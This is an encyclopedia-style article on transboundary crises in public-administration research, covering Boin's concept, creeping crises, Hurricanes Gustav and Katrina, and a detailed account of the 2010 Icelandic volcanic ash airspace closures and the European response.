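# Transboundary crises: emergencies that cross policy domains, jurisdictions and time

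## What makes a crisis transboundary

A transboundary crisis is an emergency that crosses national borders, policy domains and the usual limits of time, so that nobody is clearly in charge. The term is used in crisis management research, a branch of public administration that studies how governments prepare for and respond to emergencies. Researchers cite examples such as the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, the financial crisis of 2008, the Icelandic ash cloud of 2010 and the COVID-19 pandemic. The political scientist Arjen Boin sketched the concept in *The New World of Crises and Crisis Management* (2009), starting from what the disaster sociologist Henry Quarantelli had called "trans-system social ruptures". Chris Ansell, Ann Keller, Magnus Ekengren, Mark Rhinard and others have since developed it with Boin.

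Governments divide responsibility by territory and by task. This works well enough for most emergencies, such as a fire that a town's own brigade can put out, but some emergencies cross these divisions. In 2009, Boin expected such emergencies to become more common because modern societies depend on closely connected systems, even though the threats themselves (storms, violence, technical failure) would look familiar. This claim is about how trouble spreads, and it is compatible with life getting safer overall. Boin notes in the same article that cholera, bridge collapses and theatre fires, once common, have become rare in modern societies.

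### The standard definition of a crisis

Most of this literature starts from a definition that Uriel Rosenthal, Michael Charles and Paul 't Hart gave in 1989. *Understanding Transboundary Crisis Management* (Boin, Cadar and Donnelley, 2015) restates it for TransCrisis, a research project on crisis management in the European Union. A crisis is a shared perception of a threat to something fundamental in a society, on which authorities must act urgently and under deep uncertainty. A threat exists when people believe they may lose something valuable or see it damaged. It is urgent when they believe the danger is so close that remedies must come faster than usual. Uncertainty means that nobody has reliable information about what is causing the threat, what it will lead to or what would stop it.

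On this account, threat and urgency are beliefs, so a danger that nobody has noticed, or that people have noticed and dismissed, is not a crisis, however severe it is. Definitions differ on whose beliefs count. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard 2020) reports that the 1989 version refers to the perceptions of political and administrative elites. The TransCrisis version requires a "widely shared" perception. *The 'vulnerability paradox'*, a study of Colombia's response to the arrival of displaced Venezuelans, refers to the state's perception. The choice of definition matters little for a flood, but if a threat worries epidemiologists ten years before it worries a minister, the definition determines whether the threat counts as a crisis during those years.

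Under a rival, objective definition, a crisis is a real threat that could do serious damage, whatever anyone thinks about it. Researchers who study disasters and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supply, mostly use this definition because they can measure physical events such as floods. In the 2020 paper, Boin and colleagues use both definitions at once, which has caused a good deal of later confusion.

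### Three boundaries and five characteristics

Boin and colleagues in the TransCrisis project call a crisis transboundary if it affects, or could affect, several sectors, groups or countries, regardless of where the threat originates. Boin's own 2009 definition is stricter. It requires an acute threat to the functioning of several "life-sustaining systems, functions, or infrastructures", and that the causes of the failure or the ways to put it right remain unclear.

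The 2009 article then distinguishes geographic, functional and temporal boundaries. The financial collapse then under way was crossing geographic boundaries daily. Boin's other geographic example, a snowstorm that stranded hundreds of thousands of people in southern and central China in February 2008, stayed inside one country, so regional borders evidently count too. A functional boundary is the line between two systems or policy domains, such as finance and car making. The credit crunch crossed that line when it badly hurt American car makers, whose trouble then reached the steel industry. Functional boundaries also separate private business from the state, as in the Chinese milk crisis of 2008, when the failings of dairy companies became a public matter. An ordinary crisis also has boundaries in time, a beginning and an end, whereas a transboundary crisis has roots that go back a long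 way and effects that people may feel years later. Boin's example of deep roots is the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Boin offers all this as an ideal type, a sociologist's term for a deliberately pure description to compare real cases against. No case has to match it completely, so a crisis can be more or less transboundary, and arguments about whether an event "really" is one are often about how many of the features it has. SARS has most of them. Nobody understood the disease well when it spread from southern China to at least 37 countries. It killed fewer than a thousand people, yet it hurt the travel industry, damaged Toronto's reputation and forced the Chinese authorities to revamp their crisis management system.

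Nine years later, Boin (2018) reworked the description into five characteristics in *The Transboundary Crisis*. First, a transboundary crisis spans several countries or policy domains, with no "Ground Zero" around which responders could organise, and it looks different from each of them. One ministry may see a shortage where another sees a threat to public safety. Second, it develops slowly, often imperceptibly, in some periods and escalates rapidly in others. Third, it is hard to chart because its causes lie in another country or sector. Even basic facts are difficult to establish during the crisis, although an inquiry may explain everything afterwards. Fourth, it involves many actors with conflicting responsibilities. Fifth, it has no ready-made solution. Boin's example is cyber attacks, whose victims rarely know who is behind the disruption and know even less about who could protect them.

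This list combines the geographic and functional boundaries that were separate items in 2009, and it describes the beginning as slow and then fast, where the earlier version called it blurry. Some items describe the threat, while others describe the governments facing it, which can change. Someone may take responsibility for a problem that had no owner, or a missing remedy may be found. Other researchers have nonetheless used the list as a checklist. *Contingency Planning and Early Crisis Management*, a study of Italy's response to COVID-19, concludes that the pandemic fits all five items. That is unsurprising, and a stronger test would be to see which serious emergencies the list excludes.

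### Why small failures travel

Boin's explanation of the slow and the fast phase draws on two older books. In *Man-made Disasters* (1978), Barry Turner argued that disasters have an incubation period, in which a threat builds up before it is widely recognised. Errors accumulate because each is small and because lax habits and fixed ideas about what can go wrong stop people noticing them. Most of them would be easy to fix if anyone knew about them.

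Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) explains how failures spread. Perrow identified two properties of technological systems such as nuclear power plants. The first is complexity. The parts interact in so many ways that even the designers and operators cannot fully follow what is happening or immediately see what has broken. The second is tight coupling, a link between systems so close that a failure in one reaches the other before anyone can intervene. Without tight coupling, failures in a complex system would be puzzling but would not spread, and people could at least understand and plan for fast failures if the systems were not complex. When both properties are present, a second system has already failed by the time the operators of the first have worked out what is wrong.

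Companies and governments connect food supply, transport, energy and communications because connection makes services faster and cheaper. Failures can spread through the same connections, which is how Boin's "highways of efficiency" become "highways of failure". A fishing boat in the Mediterranean can snag a cable and paralyse internet traffic in the Far East for days. An electricity failure in one country can cause a gas failure in the next. Boin expects new technologies such as artificial intelligence and DNA editing to speed up failures and open routes for them that nobody knows about yet.

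Drawing on complexity theory, Boin and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that the tipping point from gradual development to sudden escalation tends to come when a system is working at its best, because its complexity and its usefulness peak together. If they are right, managers get their last chance to intervene when they have least reason to. The claim is theoretical, and the same researchers admit that nobody really knows why crises accelerate, stall or erupt when they do. Complexity also can't fully explain missed warnings. Boin, summarising earlier research, notes that most organisations fail to detect even threats with few causes, a predictable pattern and a long lead time.

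### Why nobody is in charge

Democratic states depend on clear divisions of responsibility, because voters and parliaments can hold officials to account only if each official answers for something definite, such as a district or a policy field. Bureaucracies are likewise divided into departments, divisions and sectors. A crisis that crosses these boundaries therefore involves many officials and agencies at once, and it is not obvious who should take the lead. The result is absent authority, where no person or body is clearly entitled and able to direct the response (Boin calls this an "authority vacuum"). Familiar disputes then resurface and intensify one another, for example between national governments and international organisations, or between central authorities and local responders.

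Governments have two standard remedies for blurred responsibility: they can coordinate, with the bodies involved negotiating who does what, or centralise, with one body taking over. Boin argues that a transboundary crisis undermines both. To negotiate, the parties must know who should take part and what authority each has, and in such a crisis they know neither. Negotiation also takes time, which is scarce.

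Boin overstates the problem at first, writing that coordination mechanisms "do not work" in a transboundary crisis. A few pages later, Boin allows that coordination may work if there is "instant trust" between organisations that have never dealt with each other, meaning that one party takes the first step without knowing whether the others will reciprocate. The milder claim is more believable, though the examples behind it are modest. In the Netherlands, private companies and the government prepare together for cyber disasters in an ICT Response Board, and Louisiana has a business emergency centre. Boin leaves open whether such arrangements can work between countries.

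Centralising power is an old response to emergencies, in which the Romans gave a dictator unlimited power. A modern state can still do it, though the process is legally awkward and often slow. Across borders, there is usually nobody to give the power to. Member states never gave EU agencies the right to make decisions in a crisis, so Boin is not surprised that Frontex, the EU's border agency, accomplished so little when arrivals of refugees and migrants peaked in 2015. In the TransCrisis framework, Boin and colleagues explain that national law usually provides a way to concentrate authority in one office once the government declares a crisis, but international law has no equivalent, and most treaties contain exceptions for crises.

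European electricity shows that countries can coordinate closely on technical matters without doing the same politically. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Transboundary crisis management in the European Union*, national grid operators have shared network codes, bilateral agreements and joint crisis centres. Governments have no comparable arrangements for political decisions, and shutting down a network is ultimately a political decision. Despite the joint centres, Bulgaria interrupted electricity exchanges with its neighbours during the winter crises of 2016 and 2017.

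When power does move upwards, the institutions that gain it may lose legitimacy, the public's sense that they are acting properly. The European Central Bank gained influence during the financial crisis with hardly any democratic control, and large groups of citizens thought its decisions were unjust. Boin sees the danger of a vicious circle in which an effective response depends on public support, a failed response uses up that support, and already weak institutions come out of the crisis weaker.

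### Gustav and Katrina

A crisis can be transboundary without crossing a national border. Hurricane Gustav hit Louisiana on Labor Day, 1 September 2008 (Boin's article gives the date as 2 September), three years after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Boin, then at Louisiana State University in Baton Rouge, uses the storm to discuss five tasks that leaders face in any crisis: preparing, making sense of events, managing a large network of responders, giving the public a credible account, and learning afterwards.

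Governor Bobby Jindal declared a state of emergency five days before the expected landfall, and the authorities evacuated New Orleans in good time. Only a handful of people died. But the state had prepared for a flood and instead faced a power cut that left Baton Rouge, the state capital, and the rest of southern Louisiana without electricity for nearly two weeks. Hospitals, petrol stations, shops, schools, banks and government services stopped working. Traffic lights went out, and people soon began to worry about food and water. With New Orleans evacuated and Baton Rouge without power, a region of two million people came to a standstill.

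Sense-making, which means collecting, sharing and interpreting information until responders have a common picture, went badly. Once the storm had missed New Orleans, officials assumed that Louisiana had escaped. The state ran its crisis centre from Baton Rouge, in the middle of the disaster area, but the full picture still took days to emerge. Officials were also slow to realise that the shelters could not cope with evacuees who were unable to return home because New Orleans had no power either. The state's secretary of social services resigned over the shelters.

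The response network included the National Guard, the federal emergency agency FEMA, churches, supermarkets and hospitals, all of which were waiting for the power to come back. Only Entergy, a private utility, could restore it, and the company appeared unprepared to do so on that scale. This form of absent authority is easy to miss because Louisiana had a governor and Baton Rouge had a mayor, and nobody doubted their right to direct the response. But they could not restore the power themselves, and Entergy had no mandate to run a city.

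Politically, it went rather well. Jindal gave two detailed press conferences a day and barely mentioned Baton Rouge. The city's mayor, Kip Holden, won re-election a month later with 70 per cent of the vote. Boin worried that this kind of success would be the hardest to learn from.

Gustav only partly fits the full concept of a transboundary crisis. It crossed one functional boundary after another, but it had a definite date, an obvious cause and a known remedy, which was to restore electricity. It is useful as a narrower example of how one failure can disable a dozen systems within a single jurisdiction, and how a government that prepared thoroughly for the previous disaster may not recognize the current one.

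The failure in the response to Hurricane Katrina, in August 2005, was more purely one of information. The year before, the United States had opened a Homeland Security Operations Center, with a huge budget and hundreds of specialists, to assemble an accurate picture of any crisis. Reports that the New Orleans levees, the embankments that keep water out of the city, had broken reached the centre but got lost there. Federal authorities took more than 24 hours to understand that the city was under water. Boin thinks the centre's information specialists could not turn operational information into strategic information, such as by concluding from a report of a breach in a particular levee that a major city was flooding and needed rescue. He does not blame a shortage of data or equipment, and remarks that crisis centres now have wall-to-wall screens. The failure was an information mismatch, in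 which the people who hold the relevant facts cannot act on them, or the facts reach those who can act in a form they cannot use.

Boin and his co-authors have divided the work of crisis management in slightly different ways over the years. Their 2015 TransCrisis framework lists seven tasks: detection, sense-making, decision-making, coordination, meaning-making (explaining the threat and giving people advice they can act on), communication and accountability. They hypothesize that doing these tasks well makes an effective and legitimate response more likely.

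A different question is what sort of organisation could carry out the tasks when the responders belong to different countries or sectors. Ansell, Boin and Keller (2010), in *Managing transboundary crises*, took it up in an exploratory paper, and Nohrstedt, Bynander and colleagues (2018), in *Managing Crises Collaboratively*, summarise the four building blocks of the answer:

- Distributed sense-making brings together the conflicting ideas that different responders have of what the problem is.
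- Networked coordination means institutions whose design supports cooperation.
- Surge capacity is the ability to overcome problems of supply, so that people and goods arrive where responders need them.
- Formal scaling procedures make clear who decides, and by what steps, as a response grows.

These building blocks can be matched fairly easily to events in Louisiana. The federal government lacked distributed sense-making during Katrina, and Entergy lacked surge capacity after Gustav. It is less clear whether the building blocks work. Nohrstedt and colleagues reviewed 74 articles on collaboration in crisis management and found that only a minority dealt with outcomes and half did not focus on any specific type of hazard.

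### Crises that creep

Forecasters watched Gustav for days. Many threats come without such clear warning, or the warning signs build so gradually that nobody reacts. 't Hart and Boin sorted crises into four types by how quickly they begin and how quickly they end.

| | Fast closure | Slow closure |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast onset** | Fast-burning crisis | Long-shadow crisis |
| **Slow onset** | Cathartic crisis | Slow-burning or creeping crisis |

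A fast-burning crisis starts abruptly and ends quickly. The Cuban missile crisis was long the textbook example. A long-shadow crisis also starts abruptly but goes on for a long time, while a cathartic crisis builds slowly and resolves quickly. A creeping crisis both builds and resolves slowly.

Real events fit the table imperfectly. Boin and colleagues suggest that for American political scientists the model fast-burning crisis is now 9/11, which Boin had used in 2009 to show how far back the roots of a crisis can go. Both descriptions are reasonable, because an event's place in the table depends on when the observer thinks it began, and historians nearly always choose an earlier starting point.

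The 2020 paper defines a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space, is foreshadowed by smaller events, gets varying degrees of attention, and receives only a partial or insufficient response from authorities. (The printed definition has "impartially", evidently a slip for "partially".) One of the paper's examples is AIDS, which was killing people in the United States in the early 1980s. Politicians did not speak of it for years, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only when the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

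The development of a threat and the attention people pay to it therefore vary separately and can diverge widely. Partial success widens the gap, because when authorities deal competently with a symptom, attention moves elsewhere while the underlying threat keeps growing. Politicians may also avoid a problem because taking it up would draw attention to their earlier neglect, or because they have no remedy to offer. Boin and colleagues observe that a society may recognise a creeping crisis and still choose to live with it, because too many people rely on its cause, such as cheap antibiotics or petrol cars. *System's Crisis Resilience as a Societal Crisis*, a study of Finnish health care, describes how institutions that expect discrete events fail to recognise a slow and ambiguous crisis as a threat and come to take it for normal functioning.

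In the 2020 paper, a creeping crisis differs from an ordinary chronic problem, such as poverty or congested roads, because it is new, surrounded by uncertainty, and capable of mobilising a whole society. This distinction is hard to maintain. The paper's examples include climate change and the build-up of antibiotic resistance, neither of which was new in 2020. It is also impossible to confirm that a problem can mobilise a society until it has done so.

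### Whether a crisis needs urgency

The two concepts conflict over climate change. For TransCrisis, Boin and colleagues make urgency a key variable, so a problem is a crisis only if there is a widely shared sense that something must happen very soon. They therefore exclude pensions and climate change. Five years later, *Hiding in Plain Sight*, which also has Boin as first author, describes climate change as a creeping crisis.

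Even in 2015, the TransCrisis researchers had trouble following their own rule that a crisis involves shared urgency. The same framework lists climate change among the new transboundary threats that Europe should expect, and it assigns one of the project's case studies to pension systems. These choices are consistent with the rule if a threat need not be a crisis yet and pension systems are a domain in which a crisis might occur. But crisis researchers plainly want to include slow dangers, which a definition based on shared urgency excludes.

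The creeping-crisis definition includes threats that are not widely recognised as crises, because it requires only some varying degree of attention. Boin and colleagues even describe a creeping crisis as an unrecognised one. By the standard of 1989 that is close to a contradiction, since recognition was what made something a crisis. They resolve this with a tipping point in attention. The threat creeps until citizens, journalists, policymakers and politicians see the damage it can do and demand immediate action, and from then on it is also a full-blown crisis in the old sense. Declaring an emergency is not enough to reach that point, and the 2020 paper mentions governments that declared a "climate emergency" but remained hesitant.

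The wider concept drops the urgency rule, which is crude but stops anyone from calling a favourite problem a crisis merely because they are worried about it. Without the rule, the case for a creeping crisis rests on an estimate of how much damage a threat could do, and that estimate is most uncertain in the early years, when it would be most useful. It therefore makes sense to keep shared urgency as a separate condition and record whether it is present. A threat that meets every condition except shared urgency may be a creeping crisis, but under the TransCrisis rule it is not yet a transboundary crisis.

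### The eight conditions

The following eight conditions are compiled from these texts, and no single author set them out in this form. Crossed boundaries and the lack of a clear start or end come from Boin's 2009 article. Slow build-up with rapid escalation, obscure causes, absent authority and the lack of a ready-made solution are based on the five characteristics of 2018. Information mismatch is a generalisation from the account of the levees, and shared urgency is the TransCrisis rule. A case can meet only some of the conditions, or meet one for only a few months.

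1. **Crossed boundaries:** the threat or its effects pass from one country to another, or from one system or policy domain to another.
2. **No clear start or end:** informed observers cannot fix a date on which the crisis began or a date on which it was over.
3. **Slow build-up, then rapid escalation:** the threat incubates with little notice and then grows or spreads faster than institutions can react.
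4. **Obscure causes:** while the crisis is going on, the people who deal with it cannot say with confidence what is driving it.
5. **Absent authority:** no person or body is clearly entitled and able to direct the response.
6. **Information mismatch:** those who hold the relevant facts are not those who can act on them, or the facts arrive in a form the others cannot use.
7. **No ready-made solution:** no existing plan, tool or policy would end the threat if somebody simply applied it.
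8. **Shared urgency:** authorities and the wider public agree that somebody must act very soon.

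## The Icelandic ash cloud of 2010

In April 2010, ash from a volcano in Iceland led governments to close most of Europe's airspace for about six days. Airlines cancelled around 100,000 flights, stranding millions of people. Outside Iceland, nearly all the harm came from the closures. Governments ordered them because international guidance was to avoid all ash, and nobody had agreed how much ash aircraft could safely fly through. Kuipers and Boin (2015), in Bossong and Hegemann's *European Civil Security Governance*, call the episode a textbook example of a transboundary crisis.

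### From the eruption to the reopening

Eyjafjallajökull, in the far south of Iceland, had shown signs of unrest since December 2009 and erupted from its flank in March. On the morning of 14 April, explosive eruptions began at the central vent and threw ash about nine kilometres high. This was modest by volcanic standards. *Volcanic Ash in the Atmosphere and Risks for Civil Aviation* (Alexander, 2013) compares it with the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which ejected more than a hundred times as much material. But the wind carried the ash away from Iceland's international airport and into some of the most crowded airspace in the world.

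The London Volcanic Ash Advisory Centre, one of nine centres that track ash clouds worldwide, detected the ash that morning. It warned Eurocontrol, the organisation through which 38 European states coordinated their air traffic. That afternoon, Eurocontrol held a video conference with national air traffic services. Norway restricted flights late in the evening, and Scotland, Sweden and Finland followed within hours.

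The flight counts below are Eurocontrol's, as Alexander gives them.

| Date | Flights in Europe | Against a normal day | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 April | 28,087 | +1.3% | Eruption; first restrictions in the evening |
| Thu 15 April | 20,842 | −27.1% | The UK, Ireland, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands close airspace |
| Fri 16 April | 11,659 | −59.2% | Closures reach Germany and eastern Europe |
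| Sat 17 April | 5,335 | −76.5% | The European Commission asks Eurocontrol for a joint plan |
| Sun 18 April | 5,204 | −79.2% | Some countries reopen their upper airspace |
| Mon 19 April | 9,330 | −66.8% | Transport ministers agree on three zones |
| Tue 20 April | 13,101 | −52.4% | The new scheme takes effect; the UK reopens at night |
| Wed 21 April | 21,916 | −22.0% | Most airspace is open |

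At first, airports announced restrictions an hour at a time. Then the weather services forecast that the wind would hold for days, and the closures became indefinite. By Saturday, airports had shut as far south as Rome and as far east as Moscow. Several large airlines, including Lufthansa, KLM and British Airways, ran test flights and reported no problems. Willie Walsh, the head of British Airways, was aboard one of them.

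Over the weekend the European Commission and Spain, which then held the EU presidency, brought together aviation authorities, air traffic controllers, airlines, airports and scientists. Eurocontrol turned the results into a plan, and the EU's transport ministers approved it by video conference on Monday 19 April. The European Parliament's *Volcanic ash crisis* (2010) lists three zones: a no-fly zone near the ash plume, a zone with small concentrations of ash where states could impose restrictions, and an ash-free zone with no restrictions. The plan came into force the next morning, at 06:00 in some sources and 08:00 in others, probably because some use universal time and others central European summer time.

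Air traffic was close to normal by Thursday 22 April, but the eruption continued for another month. Ash returned to Scotland and Northern Ireland on 3–5 May, closing airports there, and closed others in southern and central Europe a few days later.

### Flights, passengers and money

Sources agree fairly well on how many flights were cancelled. Eurocontrol counted 108,000, and the daily figures above imply a little over 100,000. Only one figure looks wrong. Kuipers and Boin say traffic fell by more than 80 per cent on 16 April, but Eurocontrol's count for that day gives a fall of 59 per cent.

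The passenger figures differ more, mainly because they measure different things. Alexander reports that the closures affected 10.5 million people and temporarily stranded 8.6 million of them. Kuipers and Boin describe all 10.5 million as stranded, while Alemanno (2010), in *The European Volcanic Ash Crisis*, reports that about ten million were unable to travel. The figures of 8.5 and 10 million that are cited as competing estimates are therefore mostly compatible.

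Kuipers and Boin put the airlines' lost revenue at 1.7 billion US dollars, and Dopagne (2011), in *The European air traffic management response to volcanic ash crises*, puts it at over 1.8 billion. The cost to the wider economy is much less certain. Alexander puts it at 1.7 to 3.3 billion euros, but later in the same article gives 3.3 billion as the losses of nine national airlines over a month, so that figure is not a reliable estimate of the total.

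The disruption spread well beyond aviation. Kenyan growers destroyed more than a million roses that they could not fly to Europe, and patients in Europe faced life-threatening delays in receiving bone marrow from North American donors. Executives told the think tank Chatham House that their companies would have needed at least a month to recover if the airspace closure had lasted a few more days. Trains and ferries did not have room for all the extra travellers, and some people waited up to three weeks for a flight home from Asia or South America. EU law required airlines to look after stranded passengers. Ryanair argued that it could not be held responsible for a volcano, but the European Court of Justice eventually ruled against it.

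### Who could decide what

The powers and the knowledge needed to reopen the skies lay with at least six kinds of organisation:

- National governments, acting through their aviation authorities, could open or close their own airspace and nobody else's.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, wrote the guidance on volcanic ash. States followed it voluntarily.
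- The London ash centre forecast where the ash would go and advised on it, but could not close anything.
- Eurocontrol managed the flow of traffic between countries. It recommended closures in north-western Europe on 15 April, and although the recommendation was not binding, the countries complied.
- Aviation regulators, such as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), applied the safety rules to airlines. The EU had its own safety agency, EASA, but was still transferring powers to it.
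- Engine makers, such as Rolls-Royce, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, knew most about what an engine could tolerate and had no say over airspace.

During the crisis, the European Commission said that it and the European Parliament "have NO role" in closing or opening airspace, but the Commission ended up leading the search for a solution.

Kuipers and Boin describe an authority vacuum in which independent national authorities had no voting rule, solidarity clause or fallback arrangement for reaching a common decision when their interests clashed. They also write that governments could not depart from ICAO's policy on their own, although they describe compliance as voluntary. The obstacle was probably political. A minister who reopened national airspace alone would have taken all the blame for a crash and gained little, because a flight from Amsterdam to Rome also needs open airspace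 in the countries in between. Christensen, Johannessen and Lægreid (2012), in *A System under Stress*, similarly trace the original response to the formal organisation of European air traffic control.

Unlike Louisiana's governor after Hurricane Gustav, every European state had both the right and the means to act, since it could open its own airspace. But no one had authority over the rule that kept all of their airspace closed.

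### How much ash is too much

The ICAO guidance was to "avoid, avoid, avoid" ash, whatever its concentration. The guidance was a response to two incidents. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet flew into ash over Indonesia, lost all four engines and glided for 12 minutes before the crew could restart them. In 1989 a KLM jumbo jet lost all four engines over Alaska. Both landed safely. The rule caused little disruption as long as eruptions happened in quiet airspace, where pilots could fly around the ash. In 2010 the ash covered much of Europe, so pilots could not fly around it.

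Forecasters could show roughly where the ash was. The London centre's maps marked the edge of the cloud at 200 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per cubic metre but gave no concentrations inside that line, so a thin haze and a dense plume looked the same. This hardly mattered while aircraft had to avoid all ash, but it became a serious problem when officials wanted to know whether some of the ash was harmless. The British Met Office modelled the cloud with software whose first version tracked radioactive fallout from Chernobyl, and the accuracy of its results was limited by the measurements put into it.

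Information about engines was harder to get. The only data readily available were decades old and came from dense, local ash clouds. Engine makers had some test results but hesitated to share them, apparently because they feared liability. Airlines had been reluctant to pay for research on safe levels of ash. The people making decisions about airspace could not interpret the forecasts they had, and they did not involve anyone who could.

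The CAA's day-by-day timeline describes how the two sides came together. On 16 April the regulator began international conference calls with almost 100 organisations to find out whether ash slightly denser than the existing limit would be safe. By Sunday the calls had reached a deadlock of sorts, because the regulators needed the engine makers to name a safe level and the makers first wanted more data on the concentrations their engines would meet. Measurements from instrumented aircraft showed low contamination. Work continued overnight in the United States, but on Monday the makers still had not all agreed.

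They held another call on Tuesday 20 April. At an emergency meeting at 17:30, the CAA's board accepted a safety limit of 2 milligrams (2,000 micrograms) per cubic metre, ten times the concentration that marked the edge of the cloud on the London maps. Airlines would have to inspect engines and airframes between flights. Nine engine makers publicly endorsed the limit, and British airspace reopened at 22:00 (Alexander gives the time as 20:00).

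Below 200 micrograms, flying was normal. Between 200 and 2,000, certified aircraft could fly if the airline inspected the engines regularly, and above 2,000 nobody could fly. Kuipers and Boin report that the ministers adopted these figures on 19 April. But the European Parliament's record describes the ministers' three zones without figures, and the CAA's timeline dates the agreement on a number to 20 April. The ministers therefore seem to have agreed on the three zones while the engineers were still arguing about the figure. This would also explain why British airspace stayed closed for most of Tuesday, when flights had already resumed across much of the continent.

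Some records misprint the new limit. The abstract of *The European regulatory response to the volcanic ash crisis* (Alemanno, 2010) gives it as 2,000 milligrams (two grams) per cubic metre, which is a thousand times too high. Alexander says very serious engine damage begins at about that concentration.

The limits kept changing after airspace reopened. On 11 May, regulators replaced the buffer of 60 nautical miles around the densest ash with an additional zone that allowed short flights in concentrations of up to 4,000 micrograms. ICAO added the new approach to its European contingency plan that December, although its experts had noted in July that nobody had set concentration limits before and that the new ones still needed research.

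### What the EU contributed

Kuipers and Boin argue that the EU's main contribution was to sense-making. Experts disagreed about where the cloud was and what it contained, nobody knew how far the disruption would spread, and it was unclear who was responsible. National authorities could not settle these questions separately. The Commission got the parties to look at the same evidence and conclude together that the policy of total avoidance could not continue.

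Kuipers and Boin offer three reasons why the EU succeeded without any formal power. Transport ministers were used to making aviation policy together in the EU's Council, so they already had a venue they trusted. The EU could also bring engine makers, scientists, regulators and airlines together on neutral ground, with the results of more than 40 test flights to discuss. Finally, it let ministers share responsibility, so none would have had to answer for the decision alone if a plane had crashed after the reopening.

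The third reason complicates the claim about sense-making. Kuipers and Boin accept that the policy changed less because of new knowledge than because of a new view of acceptable risk. Measurements and engine data helped, but by the weekend the cost of keeping airspace closed mattered more than the remaining doubts about ash. The ministers were partly working out what was true and partly agreeing to share a risk, and an organisation can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

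Credit for the solution is also open to dispute. The CAA says that it took the lead, and its conference calls started a day before the Commission asked Eurocontrol for a plan. Alexander writes that Eurocontrol was passive until the Commission pushed it into a common approach on 19 April, five days into the crisis. The British government's emergency committee, COBRA, first met that morning. Each institution's account of how quickly it acted deserves some suspicion. The calls produced a numerical ash limit and the ministers' meeting produced a joint decision, and probably neither would have been enough alone.

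In *Transboundary crisis management under the volcano* (2021), the political scientist Carlos Bravo-Laguna used network analysis to study who worked with whom during the crisis. He drew on ten interviews and a survey of people who had managed it. Many EU member states led the decision-making, while supranational organisations were instrumental in coordinating it. Most interest groups had peripheral roles. Iceland and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area but not to the EU, did not direct the response either, although the volcano was in Iceland.

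*Crisis management from a relational perspective* (Bravo-Laguna, 2024), a follow-up study, maps information exchanges among 24 organisations in the ash response. There were 211 links out of a possible 552. Eurocontrol and EASA were named as contacts most often, by 18 organisations each, followed by the European Commission with 16 and the Met Office with 15. EASA and the Commission lay on the shortest path between two other organisations far more often than anyone else, while Eurocontrol was unremarkable on this measure. Eurocontrol seems to have been a common point of contact, while EASA and the Commission connected organisations that did not otherwise talk to each other. Private companies also reported contact with international organisations more often than chance would predict, which fits the engine makers' role in setting the limit.

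These results measure contact, not influence. The 2024 network also includes the national aviation regulators of only three countries that were in the EU in 2010 (the UK, Ireland and Denmark), so it can't show how Germany or France behaved. Within those limits, the findings fit the legal position well, in that states made the decisions and the European bodies enabled them to decide together.

### Whether regulators overreacted

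During the crisis the airlines complained that the closures were excessive, and several academics later agreed. Alexander makes the most detailed case, arguing that neither the 200 nor the 2,000 microgram limit had a proper scientific or engineering basis, and that very serious engine damage begins at nearly a thousand times the higher figure. He compares the closures with the British reaction to the Hatfield train crash of October 2000, which killed four people. The rail company imposed 1,200 speed restrictions, which severely disrupted the national timetable for months and had doubtful safety benefits. Grounding aircraft can even lead to more deaths, because people travel by other means. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and road casualties stayed above normal for more than two years.

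The European Commission came to share part of this criticism. Its *Volcanic ash disruption* (2011) concludes that the old guidelines had proved unsuitable because they were too cautious.

In the regulators' defence, they had no safe limit to apply on 15 April and knew of two aircraft that had lost power in every engine after flying through ash. Aircraft were also encountering ash from this eruption. On 17 April an operator in Penzance, in south-west England, found ash on an airframe after landing, and the Ministry of Defence had similar reports from Wales and northern England. The airlines' test flights came back undamaged, but nobody had scientifically validated the results, and 40 flights are a small sample when Europe normally has more than 25,000 a day. The engine makers, who understood the danger best, did not endorse a limit until the sixth day after the eruption.

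Alexander's comparison with serious engine damage is also less decisive than it looks. He thinks that over most of Europe, wear to windscreens, turbine blades and other parts was a greater risk than engine failure. This wear would depend on how often aircraft flew through the ash. A limit for safe routine operation has to be well below the level that destroys an engine, but nobody knew how far below. EASA spent the following year looking for a single threshold and gave up for the time being, because the ash differs between eruptions. No other region had a threshold that Europe could copy.

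The first closures are therefore easier to defend than the ignorance that made them necessary. Specialists had known about the hazard for decades and had held four international conferences on it by 2007. Yet the British government's 2010 register of national risks left out volcanic ash, and Eurocontrol's long 2006 report on risk management did not mention eruptions. Iceland has an explosive eruption every five to seven years on average, though winds that could carry ash to Europe blow only about 6 per cent of the time. Regulators could have asked engine makers for ash-tolerance data at any time in the 28 years after the British Airways incident, and airlines, whose money was at stake, could have paid for the research.

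### The aviation crisis cell

On 4 May 2010 the transport ministers called for the immediate creation of a crisis coordination cell. The Commission and Eurocontrol set it up on 19 May as the European Aviation Crisis Coordination Cell. They chair it jointly, and its members include EASA and representatives of the EU presidency, airlines, airports, air traffic services and the military. Each country also names a state focal point, a contact person who links the cell to the national government.

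The cell proposes measures, shares information and tries to keep official messages consistent. Member states kept the power to open or close their airspace, as the European Commission confirmed a year after the crisis. Eurocontrol, which became the EU's network manager for air traffic, handles the operational side, and its *Disruption and Crisis Management* places the cell at the political level.

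In April 2011 the cell and more than 70 airlines took part in an ICAO exercise that simulated an eruption of Grímsvötn, another Icelandic volcano. Grímsvötn erupted on 21 May. The cell activated the same day and held its first meeting two days later, according to AIN's *Grimsvötn Eruption Could Disrupt Air Traffic in Europe* (2011). Regulators used the zones from the year before, and airlines could fly through denser ash if they had made a safety case for it.

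Airlines cancelled far fewer flights than in 2010. Some of the improvement was luck, since the disruption lasted only a few days, and it is hard to say how much the cell contributed. In the Association of European Airlines' *AEA Presidents* (2011), airline leaders acknowledge progress but complain that governments were still not fully aligned and relied too much on forecasts from London. British Airways had flown a test aircraft into an area where the forecasts showed the most ash and had found none. International Airport Review's *Europe's response to Grimsvotn* reports a sharper criticism from the industry body IATA, which said that coordination at the working level had improved but that, without a political agreement, states could still make inconsistent decisions.

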